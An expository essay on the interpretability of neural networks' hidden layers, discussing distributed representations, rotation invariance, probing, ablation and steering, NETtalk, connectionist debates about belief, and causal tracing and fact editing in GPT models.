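# Why the intermediate results of neural networks are hard to explain, and what partial explanations can offer

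## What a network computes between input and output

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, simple calculations. The input may represent the pixels of a photograph or the letters of a word, and the output may represent a label or a sound. Current language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are very large networks of this kind. A network produces many intermediate results between input and output. Anyone with access to the program can inspect them all, but often nobody can say what they mean. The reason is how networks are made, which is easiest to see by comparing them with an ordinary program.

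In a program that prints payslips, a programmer writes one subroutine to add up the hours and another to work out the tax. The number that the second subroutine returns stands for the tax because the programmer decided that it should. If a payslip is wrong, the programmer can print that number, check it against a tax table and know which subroutine to repair. A trained network also has parts that pass numbers to one another, but nobody decided what those numbers should stand for. People choose the arrangement of the parts and a method for adjusting them, and the method adjusts them until the final output is right.

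### Units, weights and training

The basic part is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and usually puts the sum through a fixed function f. With two inputs x₁ and x₂ it computes

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The unit outputs a single number, called its activation. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, that the next layer takes as input. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, a name that refers only to their position. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

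Training finds the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the basic procedure. It starts from small random weights, runs the network on examples and measures the error

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the activation of an output unit, d is the value that unit should have had, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. The procedure then works out, for every weight, how E would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. This is gradient descent. Suppose a network has one weight, equal to 3, and an input of 2, so that it outputs 6 where the right answer is 10. The error is ½(6 − 10)² = 8, and its slope with respect to the weight is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.1 the weight moves from 3 to 3.8, the output rises to 7.6 and the error falls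 to 2.88. Backpropagation is the method for computing such slopes in a network with several layers, working backwards from the output.

The sum in E runs over output units only. Rumelhart and colleagues stated that the task specifies no desired states d for the hidden units, so the learning procedure has to determine what they represent. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs therefore have the same error, even if their hidden activations differ.

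Some parts of a network can still be readable. In one of their experiments, the network learned the family relations of 24 people, 12 English and 12 Italian, whose two family trees had the same shape. It trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts (such as who Colin's aunts are) and then got the remaining four right. Six hidden units represented the people. One mostly separated English from Italian, another tracked the generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The input did not contain these distinctions, only a separate unit for each person. However, to make the weights easier to interpret, the experimenters shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large.

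### One unit per concept, or many

A network's units can represent concepts in two ways. In a local representation, one unit stands for one concept. In a distributed representation, each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) introduced the contrast in these terms in *Distributed Representations*.

| Animal | Local code, four units | Distributed code, two units |
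|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sparrow | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Dolphin | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Penguin | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

With four units, the active one identifies the animal. With two, the first unit is on for birds and the second for swimmers, so the penguin, the only animal that is both, is represented by the two units together and has no unit of its own. The advantage of using patterns grows quickly with the number of units. Ten on-off units can represent ten items if each item has its own unit, but 1,024 if each item is a pattern across all ten.

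Hinton and colleagues point out that a distributed code also generalises without any extra mechanism. If training on an example about sparrows raises the weight from the bird unit to a later "lays eggs" unit, the change also applies to penguins, because they share the bird unit. In the local code, sparrows and penguins have separate weights, so the same example would change nothing for penguins.

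The two units in the table have names only because the example assigns them. Another code could switch the first unit on for horse and penguin and the second for dolphin and penguin. All four animals would still have different patterns, but no everyday word covers horses and penguins. This code also has a drawback for the network, because a later unit that picks out the birds would have to respond to (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and no two weights and a bias can do that. The output therefore has some indirect influence on the hidden code, since later layers must be able to use it, but people may not be able to read a code that later layers can use.

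### The same output from a rotated layer

A numerical example shows how much freedom remains. In the distributed code, "bird" is still (1, 0) and "swimmer" is (0, 1), and we leave out the function f for now. If the next layer is a single output unit with weights 2 and 5, a sparrow gives 2, a dolphin 5 and a penguin 7.

We can rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees by changing the weights that lead into it, so that "bird" comes out as (0.707, 0.707) and "swimmer" as (−0.707, 0.707). To compensate, we change the next layer's weights from (2, 5) to (−2.121, 4.950).

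| Animal | Original activations | Output | Rotated activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Sparrow | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.707, 0.707) | −1.5 + 3.5 = 2 |
| Dolphin | (0, 1) | 5 | (−0.707, 0.707) | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 |
| Penguin | (1, 1) | 7 | (0, 1.414) | 0 + 7 = 7 |

Both versions give the same output in every row. But the first unit, which used to signal only "bird", now gives a mixture of both concepts, roughly bird minus swimmer, so it is zero for both a penguin and a horse. Someone who inspected that unit alone would learn little about either property. The error is also the same for both versions, so it does not lead training to favor either one.

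If W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights into and out of the hidden layer and R is a rotation by any angle, then W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x for every input x. Stretching or skewing the hidden layer also leaves the output unchanged, provided the next layer can undo it. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of best solutions for networks with two layers of weights and no function f. In one demonstration, they picked weights that solved a classification task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

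This freedom has a limit that matters for later attempts to read networks. When Braun and colleagues considered only the solutions with the smallest weights, those solutions differed only by rotations and reflections. Single activations still looked arbitrary, but rotations and reflections don't change how similar two animals' vectors are, so the training data fully determined the pattern of similarities. They also found that networks must have representations suited to the task if their output is to withstand small random disturbances of the weights, but not if it only has to withstand noise in the input. Whole vectors may therefore carry stable information even where single units do not.

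### Where the argument holds

The argument is exact for layers without f, and also for an important part of real language models. These models are transformers, which keep a running vector, usually called the residual stream, for each piece of text. Each block of the network computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output.

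The blocks contain nonlinear functions, so the proof has to show that rotating the stream doesn't change what those functions receive. It rotates the stream at the start and builds the reverse rotation into the weights through which each block reads, so the nonlinear function inside the block receives exactly the same numbers as before. The weights through which the block writes then rotate its result to match the stream, and the model's last layer undoes the rotation. Transformers also rescale the vector between blocks. If the rescaling only divides by the vector's length, the proof still holds, because rotation doesn't change length. An older variant, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the numbers, which treats one direction as special, so Ashkboos and colleagues convert such models before rotating them. They use the rotation to line up the least important directions and delete them,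 and *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to run language models on 4-bit numbers.

Inside a block, however, rotating the activations can change the output, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. In the example, the original activations are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. After the rotation, the dolphin's vector is (−0.707, 0.707). ReLU turns it into (0, 0.707), and the output drops from 5 to 3.5. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) concludes that single units after such a function are more likely to be meaningful on their own. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis.

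We can say little more than "more likely". With a large enough bias, all the sums would stay positive and ReLU would leave them unchanged. A privileged basis also doesn't force a network to give each concept its own unit, and the superposition hypothesis proposes that networks instead represent more concepts than they have units. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks with nonlinear units that draw the same picture of a skull by computing a colour for each pixel. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary gradient descent. Because the input is just a position in the picture, every hidden unit can be displayed as a picture too. The evolved network's units built the skull from fairly orderly parts, while the other network's units were a jumble that the researchers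 liken to spaghetti code. They acknowledge that this is a toy domain, but it shows that a nonlinear function does not guarantee orderly units.

Rotating the residual stream shows which weights would work equally well, but not which ones training will find. In practice, some coordinates of the stream come to stand out, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) relates this to Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that adjusts its step for each weight separately. The choice of training method can thus affect the network in ways that the error alone would not.

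### Three things one may want explained

People who ask for an explanation of a network may be asking about the training method, the trained system or one particular output. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes these. For the small network above, the training method is the rule for nudging weights. An explanation of the trained system would be "add 2 for a bird and 5 for a swimmer", which covers every animal, including untested ones. An explanation of one output would be that the penguin scored 7 because it is both a bird and a swimmer.

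It is easy to have one without the others. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code for training may fill fewer than a hundred lines while the finished network has millions of weights. Even the training method is only half understood in most cases. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that a person can know the update rule completely and still not understand how the weights change during training, because the changes are sensitive to the random starting weights and the data, and because each step changes the slopes on which the next one depends. Different people want different explanations. Someone refused a loan by a bank's network wants the reason for that refusal. A regulator is more likely to worry about future refusals, and a list of reasons for past ones may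 be little help.

### Probes, ablation and steering

If single units are unreliable, one can look for a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) along a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed combination of units. In the rotated layer, "bird" is the direction (0.707, 0.707). *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found, across experiments with 560 participants, that directions extracted from an image classifier were easier to interpret than its single neurons. Three tools for working with units and directions recur in most of the research.

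A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. Given enough labelled animals, a probe on the rotated layer would find the bird direction. It would multiply each activation by 0.707 and add the results, which gives 1 for the sparrow and the penguin and 0 for the horse and the dolphin. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this caution about probing in general.

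Ablation means removing a part, or setting it to zero, to see what changes. Colin and colleagues zeroed one unit or direction at a time and measured how far the classifier's score fell. In the original small network, zeroing the first unit takes the sparrow from 2 to 0 and leaves the dolphin at 5. In the rotated network, it moves both to 3.5. We can tell from this that the unit matters, but not what it is for. Zeroing the bird direction in the rotated network would again affect only the birds.

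Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, to change what the network does. Adding (0.707, 0.707) to the dolphin's rotated vector gives (0, 1.414), the penguin's vector, and an output of 7. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the direction affects the output. But it doesn't prove that researchers have found every place the network represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model toward or away from refusing a request, but the model may well represent refusal in other places too.

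## NETtalk: a known learning method and an unexplained network

NETtalk was a small network that learned to read English text aloud. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it by backpropagation, as they described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). They chose its parts, its training words and its learning rule, and they could print any of its weights. They also tried hard to find out what the trained network was doing, and partly succeeded.

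English spelling mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have", and the pronunciation of "read" depends on the grammar of the sentence. DECtalk, a commercial speech program of the time, looked up common and irregular words in a table of about a million bits and applied pronunciation rules to everything else. NETtalk had no such table and no rules. It took in seven letters of text at a time and produced the speech sound, or phoneme, for the middle letter. The text then moved along by one letter.

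Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Of these 26, 21 represented features of articulation, such as whether a sound is voiced or how high a vowel is, and five represented stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer was the phoneme whose code was closest to the output. The network had 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections and a bias for each of its 309 units, for a total of 18,629 adjustable numbers.

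NETtalk got 95 percent of the phonemes right after 50 passes through 1,024 words of a first-grade child's recorded speech. Early in training, it gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes, a listener could understand it. It scored 78 percent on the next 439 words from the same child, which were not in its training text. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained versions on the 1,000 most common words of a pocket dictionary and tested some of them on all 20,012 words in the dictionary.

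| Hidden units | Trained words | Whole dictionary, no further training | Whole dictionary, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – | – |
| 80 | 95% | – | – |
| 120 | 98% | 77% | 90% |
| Two layers of 80 | 97% | 80% | 91% |

These figures are for individual phonemes, so accuracy on whole words is lower. If errors occurred at random, a network that got 95 percent of phonemes right would get about 74 percent of six-letter words completely right.

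### Different weights, similar groupings

On a typical input, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active and most of the others were nearly off. A few units had an obvious function, such as one that responded only to vowels. Most were involved in more than one regularity, so the code was distributed, though not every unit was involved for every input.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore looked at the units together. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as k, and averaged each hidden unit's activation over all the cases of each pairing. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. A clustering program then joined the closest vectors into groups and kept joining groups to their nearest neighbours until it had a single tree. The tree's main split separated all the consonants from all the vowels. Below that, vowels grouped mainly by letter, while consonants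 grouped more by how similar they sounded.

They repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and nobody could find a unit in one network that did the same job as a unit in another. However, the three trees had the same overall structure and differed only in some details.

We should expect some of this. Shuffling the 80 hidden units along with their weights, like rotating a layer, changes neither the output nor the distances between the 79 vectors, and the clustering uses only those distances. Braun and colleagues proved the same kind of stability for their simplified networks. The output code must also have helped. It describes vowels and consonants largely by different features, so any network that got the outputs right had to separate the two somewhere.

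The tree is a real finding about the trained network, and it fits the network's mistakes. NETtalk seldom confused a vowel with a consonant but often confused similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thesis" and the "th" in "these". But the tree doesn't explain how the network reads a word. It shows that the long "a" of "brave" and the short "a" of "have" produce different average patterns, without showing how the surrounding letters lead to one or the other.

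### Does a working network explain anything?

Psychologists were by then building similar networks to model how people read. In *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) connected spelling units to sound units through a hidden layer and trained the network by backpropagation. It reproduced many facts about human readers, including which words they find harder and how they pronounce words they have never seen.

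McCloskey (1991) discussed this network in *Networks and Theories*. In an ordinary simulation, the theory comes first. A psychologist who thinks that readers look up familiar words in a mental dictionary and sound out the rest can write a program that does both. If the program makes mistakes that people don't make, the psychologist knows which assumptions to suspect. Seidenberg and McClelland could state their architecture, training words and learning rule, but nobody can tell from these which regularities of spelling the network picked up, which weights hold them, or how they combine when the network pronounces "have". The match with human readers is evidence that something in the network works as people do, but it doesn't show what that is. McCloskey concluded that such networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help people to develop theories.

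Seidenberg replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that the theory was never supposed to lie in the individual weights. As Goldsmith (1998) explains in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, Seidenberg distinguishes descriptive theories, which systematise the data about one task, from explanatory ones, which "appeal to a small set of concepts that are independently motivated". Here those concepts are the general principles of learning in networks, which combine with the facts of English spelling to give a theory of reading. In this theory, a single process handles regular words, irregular words and made-up words, where the rival account needs two. The theory also links two facts about readers: they do better on common words and on words whose spelling is consistent with similar words.

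The link is a good example of what the reply gets right, because it can be explained without examining the trained network. Each training example changes the weights slightly. A common word changes them in its own favour many times, and a word with many consistent neighbours also benefits from the changes its neighbours make. A rare word with an odd spelling gets neither benefit, so it should be hardest.

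Goldsmith adds that researchers can treat networks as experimental subjects. Plaut and Shallice studied an earlier network that, when damaged, made the mixture of visual and semantic errors found in deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. They varied its architecture, training procedure and testing method, but the mixture of errors hardly changed. All the versions settled into stable patterns of activity, one for each word meaning. Plaut and Shallice learned this by experimenting on several trained networks, and they could not have learned it from the learning rule alone.

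So Seidenberg has a fair answer to the charge that the work contains no theory, but I don't think it addresses McCloskey's other point. A principle that explains why rare irregular words are hard for any such network does not describe the steps by which a particular network pronounces "have" correctly.

### Robinson's eye-movement neurons

Green's *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* raised a similar objection in 1998. According to Goldsmith's reply, Green proposed that modellers use only units and rules that hold for real neurons, so that the network becomes a literal model of the brain. David Robinson, who studied the control of eye movements, had already given a reason to doubt that this would make single units any easier to interpret.

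Three systems move the eyes. One steadies them when the head turns, one makes them jump to a new target, and one follows a moving target. Each sends a command for eye velocity to the same region of the brainstem. In the usual diagram, three arrows meet at the neurons that drive the muscles. Robinson, in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, reports that recordings from cells in this region show something messier. A cell's firing rate R follows

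R = R₀ + r_p E_p + r_v E_v + r_s E_s

where R₀ is a steady background rate, the three E's are the commands for pursuit, head turns and jumps, and the coefficients r vary from cell to cell in a seemingly random way. When Robinson and Thomas Anastasio trained a network on the same task, its hidden units followed the same formula.

Suppose there are only two commands, p and v, and one cell fires at 100 + 2p + v. If we record a rate of 130, p could be 15 and v zero, or p could be zero and v 30. If a second cell fires at 100 + p − v and we record 100 from it, then p and v must both be 10. Neither cell can be labeled with a single command, but their two rates together determine both.

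In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, Robinson (1992) concluded that hidden units contain only scraps of signals, that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile, and that researchers may have to be content with higher levels of organisation. The eye-movement case supports the claim about single cells very well, since this circuit is about as simple as brain circuits get. The core of the reflex that steadies the eyes is only three neurons long. The case is weaker support for pessimism about explanation in general, because Robinson could still say what the cells did together, which was to spread three commands over many cells and reassemble them at the muscles. He could say this because physiologists already knew the three commands, whereas nobody had a list of the right signals for NETtalk in advance.

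At higher levels, more than one description can fit the same behavior. The muscles also need a signal for eye position, which the brain gets by adding up velocity over time. Robinson notes that two diagrams of this step, one with a forward path and one with a feedback loop, give exactly the same output. The trained network contained both kinds of path, and he suspected that the question of which diagram was correct might have no answer.

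### Must an explanation be short?

Lillicrap and Kording give a more general reason for pessimism, based on size. They propose that we understand a system only when we have a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. A player can list helpful rules in order of importance, but the rules left off any short list still make a large difference. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken networks were no easier to understand by reading those numbers.

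They argue that we should expect this, because most of what such a network contains comes from the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No principle implies these facts. Any description that could do the network's job would have to include them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things, so it would be long. The training code is short because the network learns these facts from the data.

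Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain can be described as compactly as a gas, which physics summarizes with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime's learning. They allow that someone may yet find a language in which trained networks have short descriptions, and they suggest that, if this is impossible, people should look for a proof.

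Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts of up to 0.5 to every weight in NETtalk and saw little effect, from which they worked out that each weight needs only about 4 bits. The whole network then takes about 80,000 bits, against nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary. But they trained this network on only 1,000 words, which would take roughly 100,000 bits at the dictionary's rate of about 100 bits per word. The weights were therefore hardly smaller than the list they had been fitted to, and the network still got one phoneme in twenty wrong. The real saving is on new words, since the larger network in the table got most of their phonemes right with no further training. A network can compress the regularities of English spelling, but not its many exceptions.

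This is the basis of the best objection to Lillicrap and Kording, which is that a network's regularities may have a short description even if its weights have none. For example, "c" is usually soft before "e", "i" or "y", as in "city". NETtalk learned soft "c" more slowly than hard "c", which is about twice as common, but it eventually pronounced soft "c" with perfect accuracy. The one-line rule therefore predicts much of what the network does with that letter, however many units are involved. Lillicrap and Kording could fairly reply that no such list of rules would cover every word in the dictionary. But rules would need to do that only if they were meant to replace the network, not if they were meant to explain how it pronounces "c".

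The objection is limited because a rule that predicts the output need not be the procedure the network follows. Later work on modular addition found that one training method can produce two different algorithms for the same task. To show that NETtalk uses the rule for "c", one would have to find a part of the network that tracks the following letter and test how changing that part affects the output.

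I also doubt that shortness is the right criterion. DECtalk's table ran to about a million bits, more than ten times the size of NETtalk, and its irregular entries don't reduce to rules. People still understood DECtalk, because they knew what each entry was for and could check one without reading the others. The trained NETtalk can be specified completely by the training program, the 1,000 words and the random starting weights, which a short code can generate. This description is compact, but McCloskey found it unhelpful.

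Chirimuuta's *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018) uses what may be a better criterion, taken from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A model is intelligible to experts if they can foresee roughly what it will do without working through the calculation. Chirimuuta applies this to programs that turn recordings from the motor cortex into cursor movements. Early programs assumed that a neuron's firing follows a simple curve as the direction of the intended movement changes. The assumption was partly false, but anyone could reason with it. Trained networks do the job better, but their builders cannot predict how they will respond. Chirimuuta expects these networks to remain less intelligible even if someone writes out the function they compute, because the equation would be too complicated to reason with.

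Understanding comes in degrees by this standard, and we understand NETtalk a little. We can predict from the tree of groupings that when the network gets a consonant wrong, it will probably produce another consonant, but we can't predict which unfamiliar words it will get wrong.

### What the method tells us about one network

Some facts about a trained network can be inferred from how it was made, usually with the help of experiments on other networks of the same kind. For NETtalk, more hidden units meant faster learning and higher final accuracy. The error rate fell along a power law, so later progress was roughly predictable from earlier progress. Damaged networks relearned faster than new ones learned. It would be reasonable to expect all of these results from a fourth network, along with a tree that splits vowels from consonants.

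These are statements about what usually happens. Learning theory tries to turn some of them into theorems, and a simple one shows what kind of knowledge that is. Suppose that training picks one network out of N possible ones, using n examples drawn independently at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For NETtalk, 80,000 bits allow 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln N is about 55,450. If the 1,000 words average five letters, n is 5,000. With δ at 0.05, the last term comes to about 2.35. The theorem thus guarantees that the error rate on new letters is at most 235 percentage points above the error rate in training, which is true of any network whatever. Bringing the term down to 10 points would take about 2.8 million letters. The measured gap for the network with 120 hidden units, from trained words to the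 whole dictionary, was 21 points. (The letters of common words are not independent random draws either, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.)

Researchers have much better bounds than this one, but looseness remains a problem. Zhao's (2026) survey of deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the field as a set of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions. Some bounds on error are valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power, can summarise what happens without fully explaining what causes it. One well-developed theory covers very wide networks whose features hardly change during training. It can explain why training reaches a good solution, but it may not explain how networks learn features, and the features are what one would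 want to understand in NETtalk's hidden layer.

A tighter bound would still describe only average accuracy. A theorem guaranteeing 95 percent accuracy on new letters would not identify which letters NETtalk gets wrong. Running NETtalk on a particular word shows its output for that word, but not the reason for that output or what it would do with words nobody has tried.

The architecture lets us make one kind of statement about a single network and a single input with certainty. The first "o" is long and stressed in "photograph" but short and unstressed in "photography". NETtalk's window reaches only three letters to either side, so when it is centred on this "o", it contains a word boundary followed by "photog" in both words. The same input always gives the same output, so every version of NETtalk with this window, however long its training, must get at least one of the two vowels wrong,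 and the weights determine which.

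## Sixteen facts in one set of weights: networks without separable parts

The difficulty of explaining NETtalk also arises in a much smaller network that doesn't have to handle the irregularities of English spelling. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network to judge whether sixteen simple propositions about animals were true. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases, for a total of 73 adjustable numbers. They argued that no part of the network stores any one of the sixteen propositions.

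### The network and its twin

The first eight input units encode the animal: 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. The last eight encode the property that the proposition attributes to the animal.

| Property | Last eight units | Units on | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleas | 00111111 | 6 | dogs, cats | fish |
| Fur | 00001111 | 4 | dogs, cats | – |
| Paws | 00110011 | 4 | dogs, cats | – |
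| Legs | 00111100 | 4 | dogs | fish |
| Scales | 00110000 | 2 | fish | dogs |
| Fins | 00001100 | 2 | fish | dogs, cats |
| Gills | 00000011 | 2 | fish | cats |
| Eggs (second network only) | 11001000 | 3 | fish | – |

Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

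Ramsey and colleagues added a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs", and trained a second network in the same way. In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts, so one can add a proposition without changing anything else. The two trained networks, by contrast, differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues held that it made no sense to ask which differences encoded the added fact.

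### Which stored fact caused the answer?

Their target was the everyday idea of belief. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler says he stayed at the hotel and came back on the train, and Clouseau concludes that he is lying. We normally assume that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and that there is a right answer as to which. In the trained network, all four hidden units and many of the weights contribute to every answer, and each weight helps store many propositions. So it seems to make no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur contributed to an answer about cats.

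Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they did not claim that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that such simple networks are too weak to account even for short-term memory. This objection weakens the conclusion about people but doesn't affect the point about the network.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that the representation of a proposition can have effects even if no separate part of the network represents it, because something spread over many units can still be a cause. She compares it to the gene for sickle cell anemia, which has a distinct effect on the body even if its chemical structure is not a meaningful unit in biochemistry. She is right, but her argument only shows that a spread-out fact could be a cause. To say which fact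 produced an answer, we would still have to separate its effect from those of the other facts in the same weights.

One proposal is that the network represents a fact as a pattern of activations across its four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" is (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that this pattern exists only while the proposition is the input, whereas people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. This is a reason not to treat the pattern as the stored fact, but standing beliefs could still lie in the weights and active ones in the activations, as Chalmers (2025) describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Explaining a single output depends most on the active beliefs. However, the pattern shows how the network responds to a question about dogs and fur, not what it uses to respond.

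Another proposal is to use regions of the hidden space instead of exact patterns. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, asks what in such a network should count as carrying content, and clusters of similar activation patterns are a natural candidate. The next layer tends to treat nearby points alike, so if "Cats have legs" falls in the same cluster as "Dogs have legs", that would explain why the network gets it right without having been trained on it. Clusters improve on single patterns because they account for new inputs. But a cluster holds many propositions, so it would correspond to something like "true of mammals" and not to any one fact.

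The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it, a test that does not require locating the belief. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion using only his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the train belief played no part. Researchers who remove parts of language models face the same problem.

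### A rule in place of sixteen facts

The input codes suggest another reason why nobody could find the facts. In the table, every property of dogs and cats switches on at least four of the last eight units, and every property of fish switches on at most three. A network can therefore get all seventeen propositions right by counting how many of these units are on and answering "true" for dogs and cats if there are at least four, and for fish if there are at most three. The same rule gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

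Two hidden units are enough to compute this. Let n be the number of active units among the last eight, and let f be 1 for fish and 0 otherwise (two of the input units are on only for fish). If each hidden unit simply switches on when its sum is positive, we can use

unit 1: n − 10f − 3.5

unit 2: 10f − n − 6.5

and have the output be "true" if either unit is on. The first comes on for dogs and cats when n is at least four, and the second for fish when n is at most three.

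This hand-built network has no part for "Dogs have fur" either, and one can't ask whether that fact contributed to an answer about cats, yet the explanation of the network is complete. The trained network may work differently, and only tests on its hidden units could settle that. But the example shows that a network can be explained even if it has no separable facts. It may lack them because it computes something other than the list of facts people had in mind.

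The seventeenth proposition is also easier to isolate than Ramsey and colleagues thought. The first two units in the code for eggs are off in all the other propositions, so the eight weights from these units to the hidden layer have no effect on the first sixteen answers. If one set these weights in the first network so that "Fish have eggs" produced exactly the same hidden activations as "Fish have fins", the network would also answer "true" to "Fish have eggs".

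Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, also offered a counterexample, a small network in which, according to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument can reply that anything separable in such cases is not truly distributed. This is fair for the eight weights, which are separable only because of the code that Ramsey and colleagues chose for eggs. But it leaves open whether one can change a single fact that shares all its weights with others.

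### Finding and editing a fact in a language model

A language model will complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where such a fact enters the computation. They run the model three times:

1. They run it normally and save all the activations.
2. They add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
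3. They keep the noise but restore one saved vector, at one layer and one position in the text.

If the restored vector makes "Seattle" likely again, it carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows which vectors carry such information. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the last piece of the subject's name recovered an average of 8.7 points at the best layer, which was in the middle of the network. Much of this recovery came from the feed-forward layers, the parts of each block that process one position at a time.

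Meng and colleagues then treated one table of weights in such a layer, W, as a memory. A vector k that identifies the subject goes in, and a vector v that carries facts about it comes out, so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and change W so that k produces it. The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

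For another subject with vector k′, the output changes by (v* − Wk) multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k). That fraction is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, so the output stays the same, and when it is a tenth, the output changes by a tenth of (v* − Wk). The ROME method refines this formula to disturb common inputs less.

This bears on the 1990 argument. The edit may change every number in the table, so no particular weight stores the fact about the Space Needle, but it can still change that one fact and leave most others nearly as they were. A fact can therefore have separate effects even if it isn't stored in a separate place, as Egan's gene analogy would suggest. However, the effects are less separate the further the vectors are from perpendicular, and a model that packs many features into overlapping directions can't keep them all perpendicular.

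Successful edits do not prove that causal tracing has found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer for each fact with how well an edit in that layer worked, mainly in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The two were almost unrelated. Some layers were better to edit than others, but once the layer was known, the tracing result barely improved predictions of how well an edit would work. Even on the variant of the editing task that favoured tracing most, it explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

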